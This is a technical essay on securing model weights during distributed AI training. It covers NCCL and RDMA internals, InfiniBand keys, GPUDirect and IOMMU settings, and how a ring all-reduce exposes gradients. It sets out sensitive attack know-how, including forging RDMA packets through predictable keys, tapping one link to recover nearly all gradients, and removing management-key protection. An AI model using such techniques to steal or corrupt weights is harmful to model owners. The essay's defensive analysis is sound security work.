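# Collective communication libraries and RDMA networking in large-scale AI training: code size, vulnerabilities, and the cost of isolating or shrinking them

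## Distributed training and the code it has to trust

Training a large language model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which exchange data many times in every step. Two technologies carry most of that exchange. Collective communication libraries, chiefly NVIDIA's NCCL and AMD's RCCL, organise the transfers within a group of GPUs. Remote direct memory access (RDMA), a networking method from high-performance computing, lets one machine's network hardware read or write another machine's memory without occupying the other machine's processor. Both handle the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions. An organisation that wants to protect the weights by trusting as little code as possible therefore has to decide whether it can remove this software and, if not, whether it can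 prevent flaws in the software from compromising the weights.

### Why training needs many GPUs

At each training step, the computer runs a batch of text forward through the model's layers, and each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers that feed the next layer. The program compares the final prediction with the real text, then works backward through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, or parameter, which measures how fast the error changes as that weight changes. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

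*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why one GPU cannot train a large model. A model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 200 GB. Training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone, because the hardware also has to hold the gradients, the activations and the optimiser's records. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin GPU, now in full production, has 288 GB. One GPU is also too slow. Assuming, roughly, that speed falls in proportion to model size, a single NVIDIA L40S would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by present standards, on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text.

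Engineers split the work in three main ways, and usually combine them. Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each GPU computes different gradients, so the GPUs have to add theirs together before the update to keep the copies from diverging. They do this through a collective operation, a data exchange in which every GPU of a group takes part. The usual one here is all-reduce, which sums a vector across the GPUs and gives each of them the result. The vector has one entry per parameter. Avesani and colleagues put it at 256 MB per update for a model the size of GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters, and the same formula gives 200 GB for the 100-billion-parameter model.

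Pipeline parallelism places a few consecutive layers on each GPU. Each GPU sends activations to the next one in the forward pass and gradients to the previous one in the backward pass. In the same small model, about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction for a batch of 32 text sequences. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across several GPUs. It typically needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over about 50 MB of data. Over twelve layers, this adds up to about 2.4 GB per batch, so engineers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links they have.

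GPUs also send parameters to one another. In FSDP and ZeRO-3, each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them. According to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on trillion-parameter training, these methods gather every parameter twice per small batch, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes a related pattern in data-parallel training. For each layer, the GPUs sum their gradients so that each holds one slice of the sum (a reduce-scatter), then collect the updated parameters from one another (an all-gather). A training step typically issues hundreds of collective calls.

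These exchanges differ in how much they reveal about the weights. An eavesdropper on an all-gather of parameters gets the model. Gradients are less useful alone, but a thief with an earlier copy of the weights, the optimiser's settings and every summed gradient since then could replay the updates to get the current weights. Activations reveal the text being processed, and matched inputs and outputs of a layer narrow down the possible values of its weights. Tampering is a separate risk, because one altered contribution to an all-reduce enters the sum, and every GPU in the group then receives the same wrong result.

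### Machines, links and the layers of software

Each machine in a cluster has GPUs, a host (its processor, main memory and operating system), and one or more network interface cards (NICs) that connect it to the network. GPUs in the same machine, or in newer designs the same rack, exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU.

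Data travels between racks through NICs and switches, over either InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network, or RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the RoCE network that Meta built for training runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. One layer of switches joins the GPUs in a rack, a second joins the racks of a zone, a third joins the zones of a building, and a mesh of links joins the buildings. Latency between buildings is about thirty times the latency within a rack. A training run of this size therefore depends on many switches, some in other buildings.

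A gradient on its way to a GPU in another rack depends on seven layers of code and equipment, here from top to bottom:

1. The training framework, such as PyTorch or Megatron-LM, which runs the training step and calls for each collective operation.
2. The collective library, NCCL or RCCL, which breaks the call into individual transfers. Some of its code runs on the GPU and some on the host, where a proxy thread hands the transfers to the NIC.
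3. The network plugin, which adapts the library to a particular kind of network. NCCL has built-in plugins for InfiniBand and for ordinary network sockets, and it can load others from outside suppliers.
4. The user-space RDMA library, which provides the programming interface called verbs. Through it a program puts a work request in a queue, and the NIC then fetches the data from memory by itself.
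5. The kernel drivers for the NIC and the GPU, which run as part of the operating system, set up the queues and open particular stretches of memory to the NIC.
6. The NIC's firmware, the software on the card that works through the queues.
7. The switches, which run firmware and often an operating system of their own.

The framework, the collective library, the plugin and the RDMA library all run inside the training process. They share its memory and its access to the GPU, so an attacker who takes over any one of them can reach the weights. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) explains that the plugin interface lets network vendors add their own code without changing NCCL. According to *NCCLbpf* (2026), NCCL loads plugins as native code without sandboxing or checking them first, and NCCL's own inspector plugin has crashed production training through bugs such as use-after-free. Some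 use-after-free bugs also let an attacker run code.

Kernel drivers can reach the weights for a different reason, which is that the kernel decides which programs and devices may access which memory. The kernel plays no part in a transfer once it is under way, because RDMA gains its speed by letting programs give work directly to the NIC. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its access controls, so the NIC's firmware matters more than the firmware of most devices. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes how NCCL's proxy thread registers GPU memory with the NIC, which can then read that memory directly. Unless the GPU has encrypted the data, the NIC handles it unencrypted, as do any switches it crosses.

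### What it means to trust code

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms of a computer system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Studying weight theft requires a broader term, the trusted code base, which here means all code whose failure or compromise could break the secrecy or integrity of the weights. NCCL enforces no security policy, but it belongs to the trusted code base because a vulnerability in it can expose the process that holds the model. "Trusted" means only that the protection fails if the code does.

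A training run can depend on code that its owner does not have to trust for secrecy or integrity. Suppose the sending machine encrypts each message and attaches a tag computed with a secret key, and the receiving machine discards any message whose tag or sequence number does not match. A switch between them may run millions of lines of firmware, but an attacker who controls it can only delay or drop messages and observe their size and timing. The switch and the cable are therefore outside the trusted code base for secrecy and integrity, although the run cannot finish without them.

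A network device can stay outside the trusted code base only if it can do its job on encrypted data. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's NVLink switches do arithmetic on data in transit to speed up collective operations. A switch that adds gradients needs them unencrypted, at least with any encryption fast enough for training, so this feature puts the switch back in the trusted code base. The same test applies to code further up the stack, which an engineer can remove from the trusted code base by deleting it or by ensuring that it handles only ciphertext and has no other access to the weights.

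### Security Level 5 and undisclosed flaws

How far to push this depends on the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged it out of reach at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from a task force that wants SL5 to be attainable by 2028 or 2029, describes the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

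Such an attacker does not depend on published flaws and can use zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the vendor has not yet found or fixed. RAND cites an earlier study of its own in which the median zero-day stayed undetected by outsiders for five years after an exploit developer had found it. RAND also warns that monitoring software and a modest stack of defences may stop an attacker with 2 zero-days but not one with 50. Prompt patching does not help against a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, but the defender can reduce the amount of code in which one would expose the weights. RAND recommends this well below SL5. From SL3 up, code that accesses the weights should include as little external code as possible. At SL4, the remaining attack surface should be small enough for people to review comprehensively, often by hand. Review time grows with the number of lines, which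 is the plainest reason to count them. The count is still a crude guide, because a short routine that parses messages from other machines may be more dangerous than a long one that no outsider can reach.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", zones cut off from outside networks that run only the minimum of approved and signed software. They also want hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even for an attacker in full control of the machines inside. If the cap holds, a flaw in NCCL is much less useful for stealing weights, which weakens the case for spending heavily to shrink the library. I would not rely on the cap alone, though, and neither does RAND, which calls for eight independent security layers at SL5. The cap also doesn't prevent sabotage, since an attacker can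 corrupt a model without sending much data out.

### Four positions of attack

A cluster with no outside connection can still have an intruder in it. The draft standard lists insiders, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins among the ways in. What intruders can do next depends on where they end up.

An attacker on the wire or in a switch, with no control of any training machine, can record, alter, drop and inject packets there. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), a study of RDMA's security mechanisms, covers both this kind of attacker and attackers on the connected machines. The direct defense against the network attacker is to encrypt and authenticate traffic between the endpoints.

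An attacker on a compromised machine in the same cluster has administrator rights there but none on the victim's machine. *NeVerMore* (2022), a study of remote storage over RDMA, calls this attacker the remote administrator, who can change the compromised machine's NIC address and send forged packets to either end of a connection between two other machines. An encrypted channel between those two machines blocks the forgeries. Encryption helps less if the compromised machine belongs to the training job itself, because that machine holds valid keys and takes part in the collective operations. Under data parallelism, its GPUs may already contain the whole model.

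An attacker who has an ordinary account on a training machine, or has broken into a minor service there, can run an unprivileged process that shares the host and the NIC with the training process. *NeVerMore* treats this local attacker as a separate case because encryption between machines does not stop the attack. The attacker never learns the keys, but the machine sends the attacker's messages through the same protected channel as everyone else's. The defence therefore has to come from the isolation between processes on the host and on the NIC.

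An attacker who controls the host operating system can read and change any ordinary process and bypass any protection that hardware doesn't enforce. Chipmakers designed trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine, to defend against such an attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's version, treats even the PCIe link between processor and GPU as untrusted, because whoever controls the host can read or alter what crosses it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), combining Intel's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps the host's kernel out of the protected memory and encrypts both the PCIe link and NVLink.

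The protected virtual machine removes the host's kernel from the trusted code base, but most of the communication stack stays in it, because the virtual machine runs its own operating system, the training framework and NCCL. Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for a GPU whose own hardware blocks the host from reaching its memory, whatever software the host runs. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on the processor's trusted execution environment for this.

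## How RDMA and GPUDirect move data past the operating system

Whether an engineer has to trust the kernel, the NIC or both depends on which of them handles a transfer. In ordinary networking, the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles almost every step. To send data, a program makes a system call, which switches the processor from the program's code to the kernel's. The kernel copies the data from the program's memory into its own buffers, cuts it into packets, adds the TCP and IP headers, and checks each packet against the administrator's firewall rules. The NIC's driver then passes the packets' locations to the NIC, which fetches them.

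On the receiving machine, the NIC writes the packets into kernel buffers and interrupts the processor. The kernel reads the headers to find which program the data belongs to. When that program makes a system call to receive the data, the kernel copies it again. Moving data from one GPU to another requires two more copies, one from the GPU to main memory on the sending machine and one from main memory to the GPU on the receiving machine.

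Sending data through the operating system is too slow for training. At the 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth that NVIDIA lists for each Rubin GPU, one extra copy in main memory would add 0.45 TB/s of reads and 0.45 TB/s of writes per GPU. According to *Challenges of the RDMA Subsystem*, a 2019 talk to Linux developers by Mellanox, a NIC maker that NVIDIA has since bought, the gain from RDMA was five to ten times over classical networking. The gap was growing for small messages, partly because security fixes were slowing system calls.

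### An RDMA write, step by step

Suppose a training process on machine A has to write a block of gradients into the memory of a process on machine B. On Linux, with the verbs interface, both processes first go through the set-up, and every step of it involves the kernel:

1. Open the device. The process opens a file such as /dev/infiniband/uverbs0 and sends its commands to the kernel through it.
2. Create a protection domain, a group of connections and memory that the NIC allows to be used together.
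3. Register memory. The process names a start address, a length and a set of permissions. The kernel pins the memory, which means that it keeps the data at a fixed physical address, and gives the NIC a table for finding it. The process gets back a local key for its own use and a remote key for other machines. The registered stretch is a memory region.
4. Create a queue pair inside the protection domain, along with a completion queue, in which the NIC reports finished work.
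5. Connect the queue pair. The two processes exchange queue pair numbers and starting sequence numbers, and B also sends the address and remote key of the region that A may write to. Each process then has the kernel load the other side's details into its own NIC.

The transfer itself takes three more steps, and the kernel takes part in none of them:

6. Post a request. A's process puts an entry in its send queue with the local address, the length, the remote address and the remote key. It then writes to a register on the NIC to announce the new entry.
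7. Move the data. A's NIC reads the gradients from memory and sends them as packets. B's NIC checks the packets, writes the data to memory and returns an acknowledgement.
8. Poll for completion. A's process reads its completion queue, which is in its own memory, until an entry shows that the write has finished.

The process can reach the NIC's register in step 6 because the kernel mapped that register into the process's memory during set-up. Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access* calls set-up through the kernel the slow path and the direct transfers the fast path. A training process uses the slow path mostly at the start and the fast path for every transfer. B's processor takes no part in a plain write, and B's process isn't notified of it, so the two sides need another signal to confirm that the data has arrived.

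The kernel can still impose rules during set-up. It limits how much memory an unprivileged process may pin. It also keeps its own record of which process owns each queue pair and memory region, prevents processes from using one another's, and cleans up when a process exits. Other machines cannot access a region unless the process enables remote access. The Linux man page *ibv_reg_mr(3)* lists separate permissions for remote reads, remote writes and remote atomic operations (small updates that the NIC carries out as one indivisible step).

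For these reasons the kernel documentation describes verbs as safe for unprivileged processes, which would include those run by a local attacker with an ordinary account. That judgement depends on the kernel code behind the interface, and Mellanox counted more than 150 distinct commands in the interface in 2019. It also reported that the original way of passing commands to the kernel turned out in 2016 to be a serious security hole, after more than a decade of use.

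### What the receiving NIC checks

Once the queue pairs are connected, B's NIC is the only thing that stands between an incoming packet and B's memory. It compares the packet's fields with the records from the set-up:

| Field in the packet | Size | What the NIC requires |
|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | An existing, connected queue pair |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | The next number expected on that queue pair |
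| Remote key | 32 bits | A registered region in the same protection domain as the queue pair |
| Address and length | 64 and 32 bits | Every byte lies inside that region |
| Operation | 8 bits | The region and the queue pair both permit it |
| Checksum | 32 bits | It matches the packet's contents |

A long write takes many packets, and only the first carries the remote key, the address and the length. The receiving NIC writes the data from the rest to consecutive addresses, so the later packets need only the correct queue pair number, sequence number and operation.

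*Bedrock*, a paper by Xing, Hsu and colleagues on a defence system that runs inside programmable network switches, reports that if a check fails, the NIC drops the packet without telling the application. Some failures, such as a request for an operation that the queue pair doesn't allow, can also push the queue pair into an error state and break the connection. An attacker may therefore be able to interrupt a training run without reading or changing its memory.

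Nothing in the table proves who sent the packet. The queue pair number, sequence number and remote key are sent unencrypted, and anyone who supplies the right values passes the checks. The checksum catches only accidental damage. Its algorithm is public and uses no secret, so a forger can compute a valid one. An eavesdropper who records the start of one write has the queue pair number, key and address for the next, and can work out the sequence number by counting packets.

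NICs often don't choose the first three fields at random, which makes them easier to guess for an attacker who can't see the traffic. Random values would leave 80 unknown bits, in addition to the address, and make blind forgery hopeless. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* shows sample output from a transfer test between two machines. The queue pair numbers, in hexadecimal, are 1ac and 1a9, and the remote keys are 23beb2 and 23beaf. Both pairs differ by three. Random 32-bit keys would almost never be that close, so each NIC probably counts upward from a similar starting point. Researchers have exploited such patterns in laboratory attacks.

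The protection domain limits which connections a stolen key works on. If B's process puts its connection to A in one domain and its connection to a third machine in another, a key for A's region fails on the third machine's connection. Verbs doesn't require separate domains, so the programmer has to choose to create them.

### InfiniBand's other keys and the subnet manager

The memory checks are the same on InfiniBand and RoCE. InfiniBand adds a central authority, the subnet manager, a program that runs on a server or a dedicated appliance. It discovers every device on the network, gives each port an address, works out the routes and loads them into the switches. It also hands out or controls several other keys. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, these keys are all access tokens and none is used for encryption.

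The 16-bit partition key divides the network into groups called partitions. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one marks the sender as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. The receiving NIC discards a packet whose partition key doesn't match its own table, and the neighbouring switch can do the same if the operator turns that on. The subnet manager fills each NIC's table, and a program can only choose partitions from its own NIC's table. An operator who puts two training jobs in separate partitions therefore stops either job from reaching the other's memory, even with a stolen remote key.

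Each port has its own management key and ignores commands to change its settings that arrive without it. How well this works depends on the protection level and the lease period. At the lowest protection level, a port includes the key in its reply to a request for its settings, so anyone able to send the request can learn it. A port that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager. If the manager doesn't answer before the lease runs out, the port drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over after a crash. An attacker who first silences the subnet manager could exploit the same rule. An operator can make the lease infinite, but this makes recovery harder.

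The queue key protects unreliable datagrams, a type of RDMA traffic in which one queue pair accepts messages from many senders. The receiver drops any packet with the wrong queue key. This key matters less for training because bulk transfers mostly use connected queue pairs. A separate subnet manager key stops a rogue manager from taking over the network by announcing a higher priority than the real one.

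In *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, NVIDIA argues that even an attacker with administrator rights on a compromised server can't override the keys, because the hardware enforces them. The hardware does enforce the key check, but an administrator on machine A can read B's remote key out of the training process's memory and present it on the existing connection, and B's NIC will accept it. NVIDIA also describes forging device identities as nearly impossible, but its own security guide undercuts that claim. The subnet manager learns a device's identity by querying the device, so a compromised NIC can report a false identity, and the guide recommends that operators keep a fixed list of every device and its place in the network.

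RoCE has no subnet manager. It carries the same RDMA messages inside ordinary UDP and IP packets on Ethernet, which changes how operators separate groups and who can forge a packet:

| | InfiniBand | RoCE |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and routes | The subnet manager assigns them | Ordinary Ethernet and IP methods |
| Checks on memory access | Remote keys, protection domains, sequence numbers | The same |
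| Separation of groups | Partitions, enforced by NICs and optionally by switches | Virtual networks and filters in the Ethernet switches |
| Forging by a machine's administrator | Harder, because the NIC hardware builds the headers of connected traffic | Easier, because the administrator can send raw packets with any header |
| Default encryption | None | None |

RoCE shares its wires and address formats with ordinary traffic, so the kernel has to stop unprivileged programs from writing their own address headers, as Mellanox points out. An administrator can still write them. InfiniBand is therefore stronger against an attacker who controls one machine's operating system and nothing else, but the two are equally open to an attacker on the wire or in a switch. With InfiniBand, an operator also has to trust the subnet manager's code for isolation, because whoever controls it decides which machines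 share a partition.

### How GPU memory becomes reachable from the network

A NIC normally reads and writes main memory, so a GPU would have to copy its data there before each send. GPUDirect RDMA removes this copy. A device on the PCIe bus, which connects the processor, GPUs and NICs, can make its own memory accessible through a range of the machine's physical addresses. Engineers call this range a BAR, after the base address register that holds its starting address. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* explains that other devices can access this memory with the same reads and writes they use for main memory.

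The training process registers a GPU buffer much as it registers main memory in step 3. But the kernel's usual function for pinning memory doesn't work on GPU memory, so NVIDIA's GPU driver has to pin the buffer, map it into the window and pass the resulting addresses to the NIC's driver. Linux has two ways for the drivers to cooperate.

The older one is nvidia-peermem, a kernel module that comes with NVIDIA's GPU driver and connects the GPU to the kernel's InfiniBand code. It works only if the administrator patches the kernel or installs NVIDIA's network driver package. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* records a locking bug in the interface the module relies on, which could freeze the kernel.

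The newer way is DMA-BUF, Linux's general mechanism for sharing a buffer between devices. The process requests that the GPU driver export the buffer and receives a file descriptor, a number that identifies the buffer. It passes the descriptor to a special registration call in the verbs library, and the NIC's driver then requests access from the GPU driver. NVIDIA now recommends this method, which needs Linux 5.12 or later and the open-source version of NVIDIA's GPU kernel driver. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths* announced that nvidia-peermem is deprecated from kernel 6.8 on. According to the *GPU troubleshooting* page of NVIDIA's NCCL documentation, NCCL detects DMA-BUF and uses it automatically.

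DMA-BUF is a modest improvement for someone trying to trust less code. It removes one kernel module and a set of patches that the Linux project doesn't maintain. It also gives the GPU driver a defined way to withdraw a buffer. Every driver that has imported the buffer must then stop using it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*.

NVIDIA's driver lets only the process that owns GPU memory register it. An older scheme, which NVIDIA deprecated in CUDA 6.0, let any process register the memory if it knew two numeric tokens, one of them random. Once the owner has registered a buffer, the buffer is an ordinary memory region with a remote key. A machine that presents the key on a suitable connection can read or write the buffer, as far as the permissions allow, without involving the GPU's programs or the host's processor. The buffer holds whatever the training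 job has put there, such as summed gradients or, under FSDP and ZeRO-3, slices of the model's weights.

### What the IOMMU can restrict

The checks in the NIC stop outsiders, but an attacker who controls the NIC's firmware may be able to ignore them. The IOMMU, a hardware unit beside the processor, defends against a hostile device by translating the addresses devices use and refusing any that the kernel hasn't mapped. In principle, it can confine a NIC to exactly the buffers that processes have registered.

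GPUDirect RDMA often leads operators to turn this protection off. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, it requires physical addresses to be the same for every device, so administrators have to disable the IOMMU or set it to pass addresses through unchanged. The NCCL documentation says administrators should also disable PCI Access Control Services (ACS) on bare-metal machines, which don't run virtual machines. With ACS on, PCIe switches can send traffic between two devices through the processor, where the IOMMU can check it, but this detour slows GPUDirect badly or makes it hang. AMD gives the same advice about ACS for clusters of its GPUs.

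On a machine configured this way, a NIC with hostile firmware can access all of main memory, including the kernel's, and any GPU memory that the driver has mapped into the window. It could rewrite the kernel, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the NIC's firmware as much as on the kernel. This is a stronger reason to count the firmware in the trusted code base than the fact that data passes through the NIC.

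Machines that run virtual machines can't take this shortcut, because virtual machines need ACS. NVIDIA recommends Address Translation Services (ATS) on the NIC for these machines. The NIC requests an address translation from the IOMMU, caches it and then uses the translated address directly, which recovers most of the speed. However, the IOMMU doesn't check addresses that the NIC has marked as translated. ATS therefore protects well against a faulty driver that requests the wrong memory, but poorly against NIC firmware that falsely marks addresses as translated.

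DMA-BUF may ease the conflict over time because it makes the kernel set up a mapping for one known pair of devices instead of relying on all devices sharing the same addresses. The ACS setting still determines whether the traffic passes a point where the IOMMU can check it.

### What the kernel loses

On an ordinary connection, the kernel can inspect, filter and log each packet. Mellanox told the Linux developers that RDMA hardware takes packets before they reach the kernel's normal networking code, so they skip the firewall, the traffic statistics and the small monitoring programs that administrators load into the kernel (BPF). An administrator on machine B can't write a host firewall rule to block a remote read of one buffer, and the kernel can't log which addresses another machine has read. Xing and colleagues single out the missing audit trail because the victim's own logs would not record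 a theft by remote read.

How much this loss matters depends on the attacker. Someone who controls the kernel would disable its filters and logs. The kernel's access to traffic would help against an attacker on another machine or an unprivileged process on the same one, mostly for detecting an attack and reconstructing it later. Even then, a packet filter can inspect little if the sending program has already encrypted its data, as many programs do on ordinary connections.

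The kernel can also deny a process access to the RDMA device, cap the memory the process registers, or destroy a queue pair. A policy at registration could reject any region that grants remote reads. This would add no overhead to transfers and would stop other machines from pulling data out, but a compromised process could still push data out itself.

Kernel bypass takes the kernel's TCP/IP code out of the path of the training data, but the kernel stays in the trusted code base because it still creates every mapping that the NIC uses. The NIC must also enforce the separation between processes. Mellanox acknowledged that, although published standards guide the hardware, much of the information needed to vet a particular device is secret, and the specifications are vast even for those who have them. This makes RAND's SL4 condition of comprehensive human review hard to meet.

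### The risk analysis of 2007

The designers of RDMA for the internet knew about most of these problems. *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007), published as the internet standard RFC 5042, goes through the possible attacks one by one. It covers RDMA over TCP, a rival of InfiniBand and RoCE that AI clusters rarely use, but its model of the NIC draws partly on InfiniBand, and most of its reasoning also applies to InfiniBand and RoCE.

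Pinkerton and Deleganes divided attackers into those on the network, those at the other end of a connection, and those on the same machine. They saw end-to-end encryption and authentication of the traffic as the only remedy against the first group. They required every NIC that follows the standard to support IPsec, a protocol that protects each packet at the network layer, but they didn't require anyone to turn it on.

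They also explained why TLS, the usual protection for web traffic, doesn't suit RDMA. If TLS runs underneath RDMA, the receiver may have to wait for earlier packets before it can decrypt later ones, which defeats the purpose of placing data straight into memory. If TLS runs on top, it protects the data but not the RDMA headers, so an attacker can alter a header to make the data land in the wrong buffer. The same applies to a training job that encrypts its gradients on the GPU and then sends them through an unprotected RDMA connection. An attacker can't read the gradients but can still misdirect or corrupt them, and an authentication tag would reveal the damage only after the NIC had written to memory.

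To guard against attackers at the other end of a connection, the standard requires the NIC to check that every access stays inside the registered buffer. It tells implementers to make the next remote key hard to predict and to reuse keys as slowly as possible. It recommends a separate protection domain for each connection, except where connections are mutually trusted. Makers of InfiniBand and RoCE hardware do not have to follow these rules, and the predictable keys found later are a problem the standard had explicitly warned about.

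Its advice on timing conflicts with how GPU clusters run. A program should withdraw remote access to a buffer as soon as a transfer finishes, before checking or using the contents, because otherwise the other machine can change them after the check. It should also clear old data from a buffer before granting remote reads. But pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA's developer guide calls it essential for performance to leave buffers pinned after a transfer and reuse them. A buffer that stays registered with its remote key intact remains remotely accessible between transfers, possibly for the whole run.

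A program can leave memory pinned and still close it to other machines. RDMA provides memory windows for this. A window grants narrower access within a region, and the program opens or closes it by sending a request to the NIC, without involving the kernel. Windows require extra requests and programming, which few people seem willing to take on. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows.

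## How NCCL and RCCL exchange gradients between GPUs

Training programs usually call a function such as ncclAllReduce and leave the verbs interface to the collective library, which registers the memory, exchanges the remote keys and posts the writes. NVIDIA publishes NCCL's source code but documents little of its inner workings. In *Demystifying NCCL*, researchers at ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Broadcom worked out much of the design from the code of version 2.19.1. NVIDIA has since added a lot, mostly alongside the older code.

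### A ring all-reduce by hand

Suppose four GPUs each hold a vector of four gradients, and every GPU needs the sum of all four vectors. NCCL's ring algorithm arranges the GPUs in a circle, and each GPU sends only to the next. It cuts each vector into as many segments as there are GPUs, so each segment here is a single number. The starting values below are chosen so that the digits of a partial sum show which GPUs have contributed to it. Bold marks the number that has just changed.

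| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| Step 1 | 1, 2, 3, **4004** | **11**, 20, 30, 40 | 100, **220**, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, **3300**, 4000 |
| Step 2 | 1, 2, **3303**, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, **4044** | **111**, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, **2220**, 3300, 4000 |
| Step 3 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
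| Step 4 | **1111**, 2222, 3303, 4004 | 11, **2222**, 3333, 4044 | 111, 220, **3333**, 4444 | 1111, 2220, 3300, **4444** |
| Step 5 | 1111, 2222, 3303, **4444** | **1111**, 2222, 3333, 4044 | 111, **2222**, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2220, **3333**, 4444 |
| Step 6 | 1111, 2222, **3333**, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, **4444** | **1111**, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, **2222**, 3333, 4444 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds its own 10 and gets 11. At the same time, GPU 1 sends 20 to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends 300 to GPU 3, and GPU 3 sends 4000 to GPU 0. After step 3, each GPU has one finished sum. In steps 4 to 6, the GPUs pass the finished sums around the ring without any more adding. NCCL's code divides the same work into seven steps because it combines each receive with the send that follows, so the first step only sends and the last only receives.

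In every step, each GPU sends one segment, which is 1/n of the data for n GPUs. Each half of the algorithm takes n − 1 steps. For a vector of S bytes, each GPU therefore sends

2 × (n − 1) × S/n = 2(n − 1)/n × S.

With four GPUs this is 1.5 times the data (six numbers for a vector of four), and it approaches twice the data as the number of GPUs grows. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to predict the traffic of data-parallel training before a run starts.

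A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB/s in each direction. To all-reduce a 1 GB vector over such links, a GPU in a ring of four sends 1.5 GB, which takes 30 ms. In a ring of 1,024 GPUs, it sends almost 2 GB, which takes about 40 ms. Receiving takes no extra time because the link carries traffic both ways at once. Latency does add time because each step must wait for the previous one. *Demystifying NCCL* gives a latency of about 6 µs per hop for the protocol that NCCL uses for large messages, so the 2,046 steps of the larger ring add at least 12 ms.

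The table also shows how much an eavesdropper on a single link learns. Between GPU 0 and GPU 1, steps 4 to 6 carry the finished sums 2222, 1111 and 4444, three quarters of the result. In a ring of 1,024 GPUs, any one link carries 99.9% of the summed gradient, nearly all a thief would need to keep an older copy of the weights up to date. NCCL often runs several rings over different NICs, and a thief would then have to tap a link in each. When engineers also split the model across GPUs, each ring carries only the gradients for its slice of the model.

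### One transfer between two machines

When two neighbours in the ring are in different machines, the data goes through the NICs. NCCL 2.19.1 copies the data through an intermediate buffer instead of sending it straight from the memory where the program keeps its gradients. If the GPU and the NIC sit on the same PCIe switch, this buffer is in GPU memory and the NIC reads it directly through GPUDirect RDMA. Otherwise the buffer is in main memory.

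NCCL opens two queue pairs for every pair of GPUs that communicate. One carries the data, and the other carries short control messages in the opposite direction, so that they don't wait behind the bulk traffic. A transfer then goes as follows:

1. The receiver's proxy thread announces a free buffer. It sends a clear-to-send message, a small RDMA write into the sender's memory with the buffer's address, its remote keys and a tag.
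2. The sending GPU's code fills a slot of its own buffer, up to 512 KiB, and notifies the proxy thread on its host.
3. The sender's proxy thread posts one or more RDMA writes. Its NIC reads the slot and sends the data to the address from step 1.
4. The same thread posts a final write with a number attached, which produces an entry in the receiver's completion queue. For large messages on networks with adaptive routing, this write has no payload at all, and the number gives the size of the transfer. The bulk packets can then take different paths and arrive in any order, while the final write still marks the end.
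5. The receiver's proxy thread finds the entry. Some of the data may still be crossing the PCIe bus to the GPU, so the thread posts a dummy RDMA read on a queue pair connected to itself. This loop-back read never leaves the machine, but it can't complete until the earlier writes have reached GPU memory.
6. The proxy thread tells the receiving GPU's code that the slot is ready. The GPU adds its own numbers and fills a slot for the next GPU in the ring.

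NCCL splits an operation into parallel streams called channels, each of which typically has eight buffer slots. While the NIC sends the data in one slot, the GPU can fill the next.

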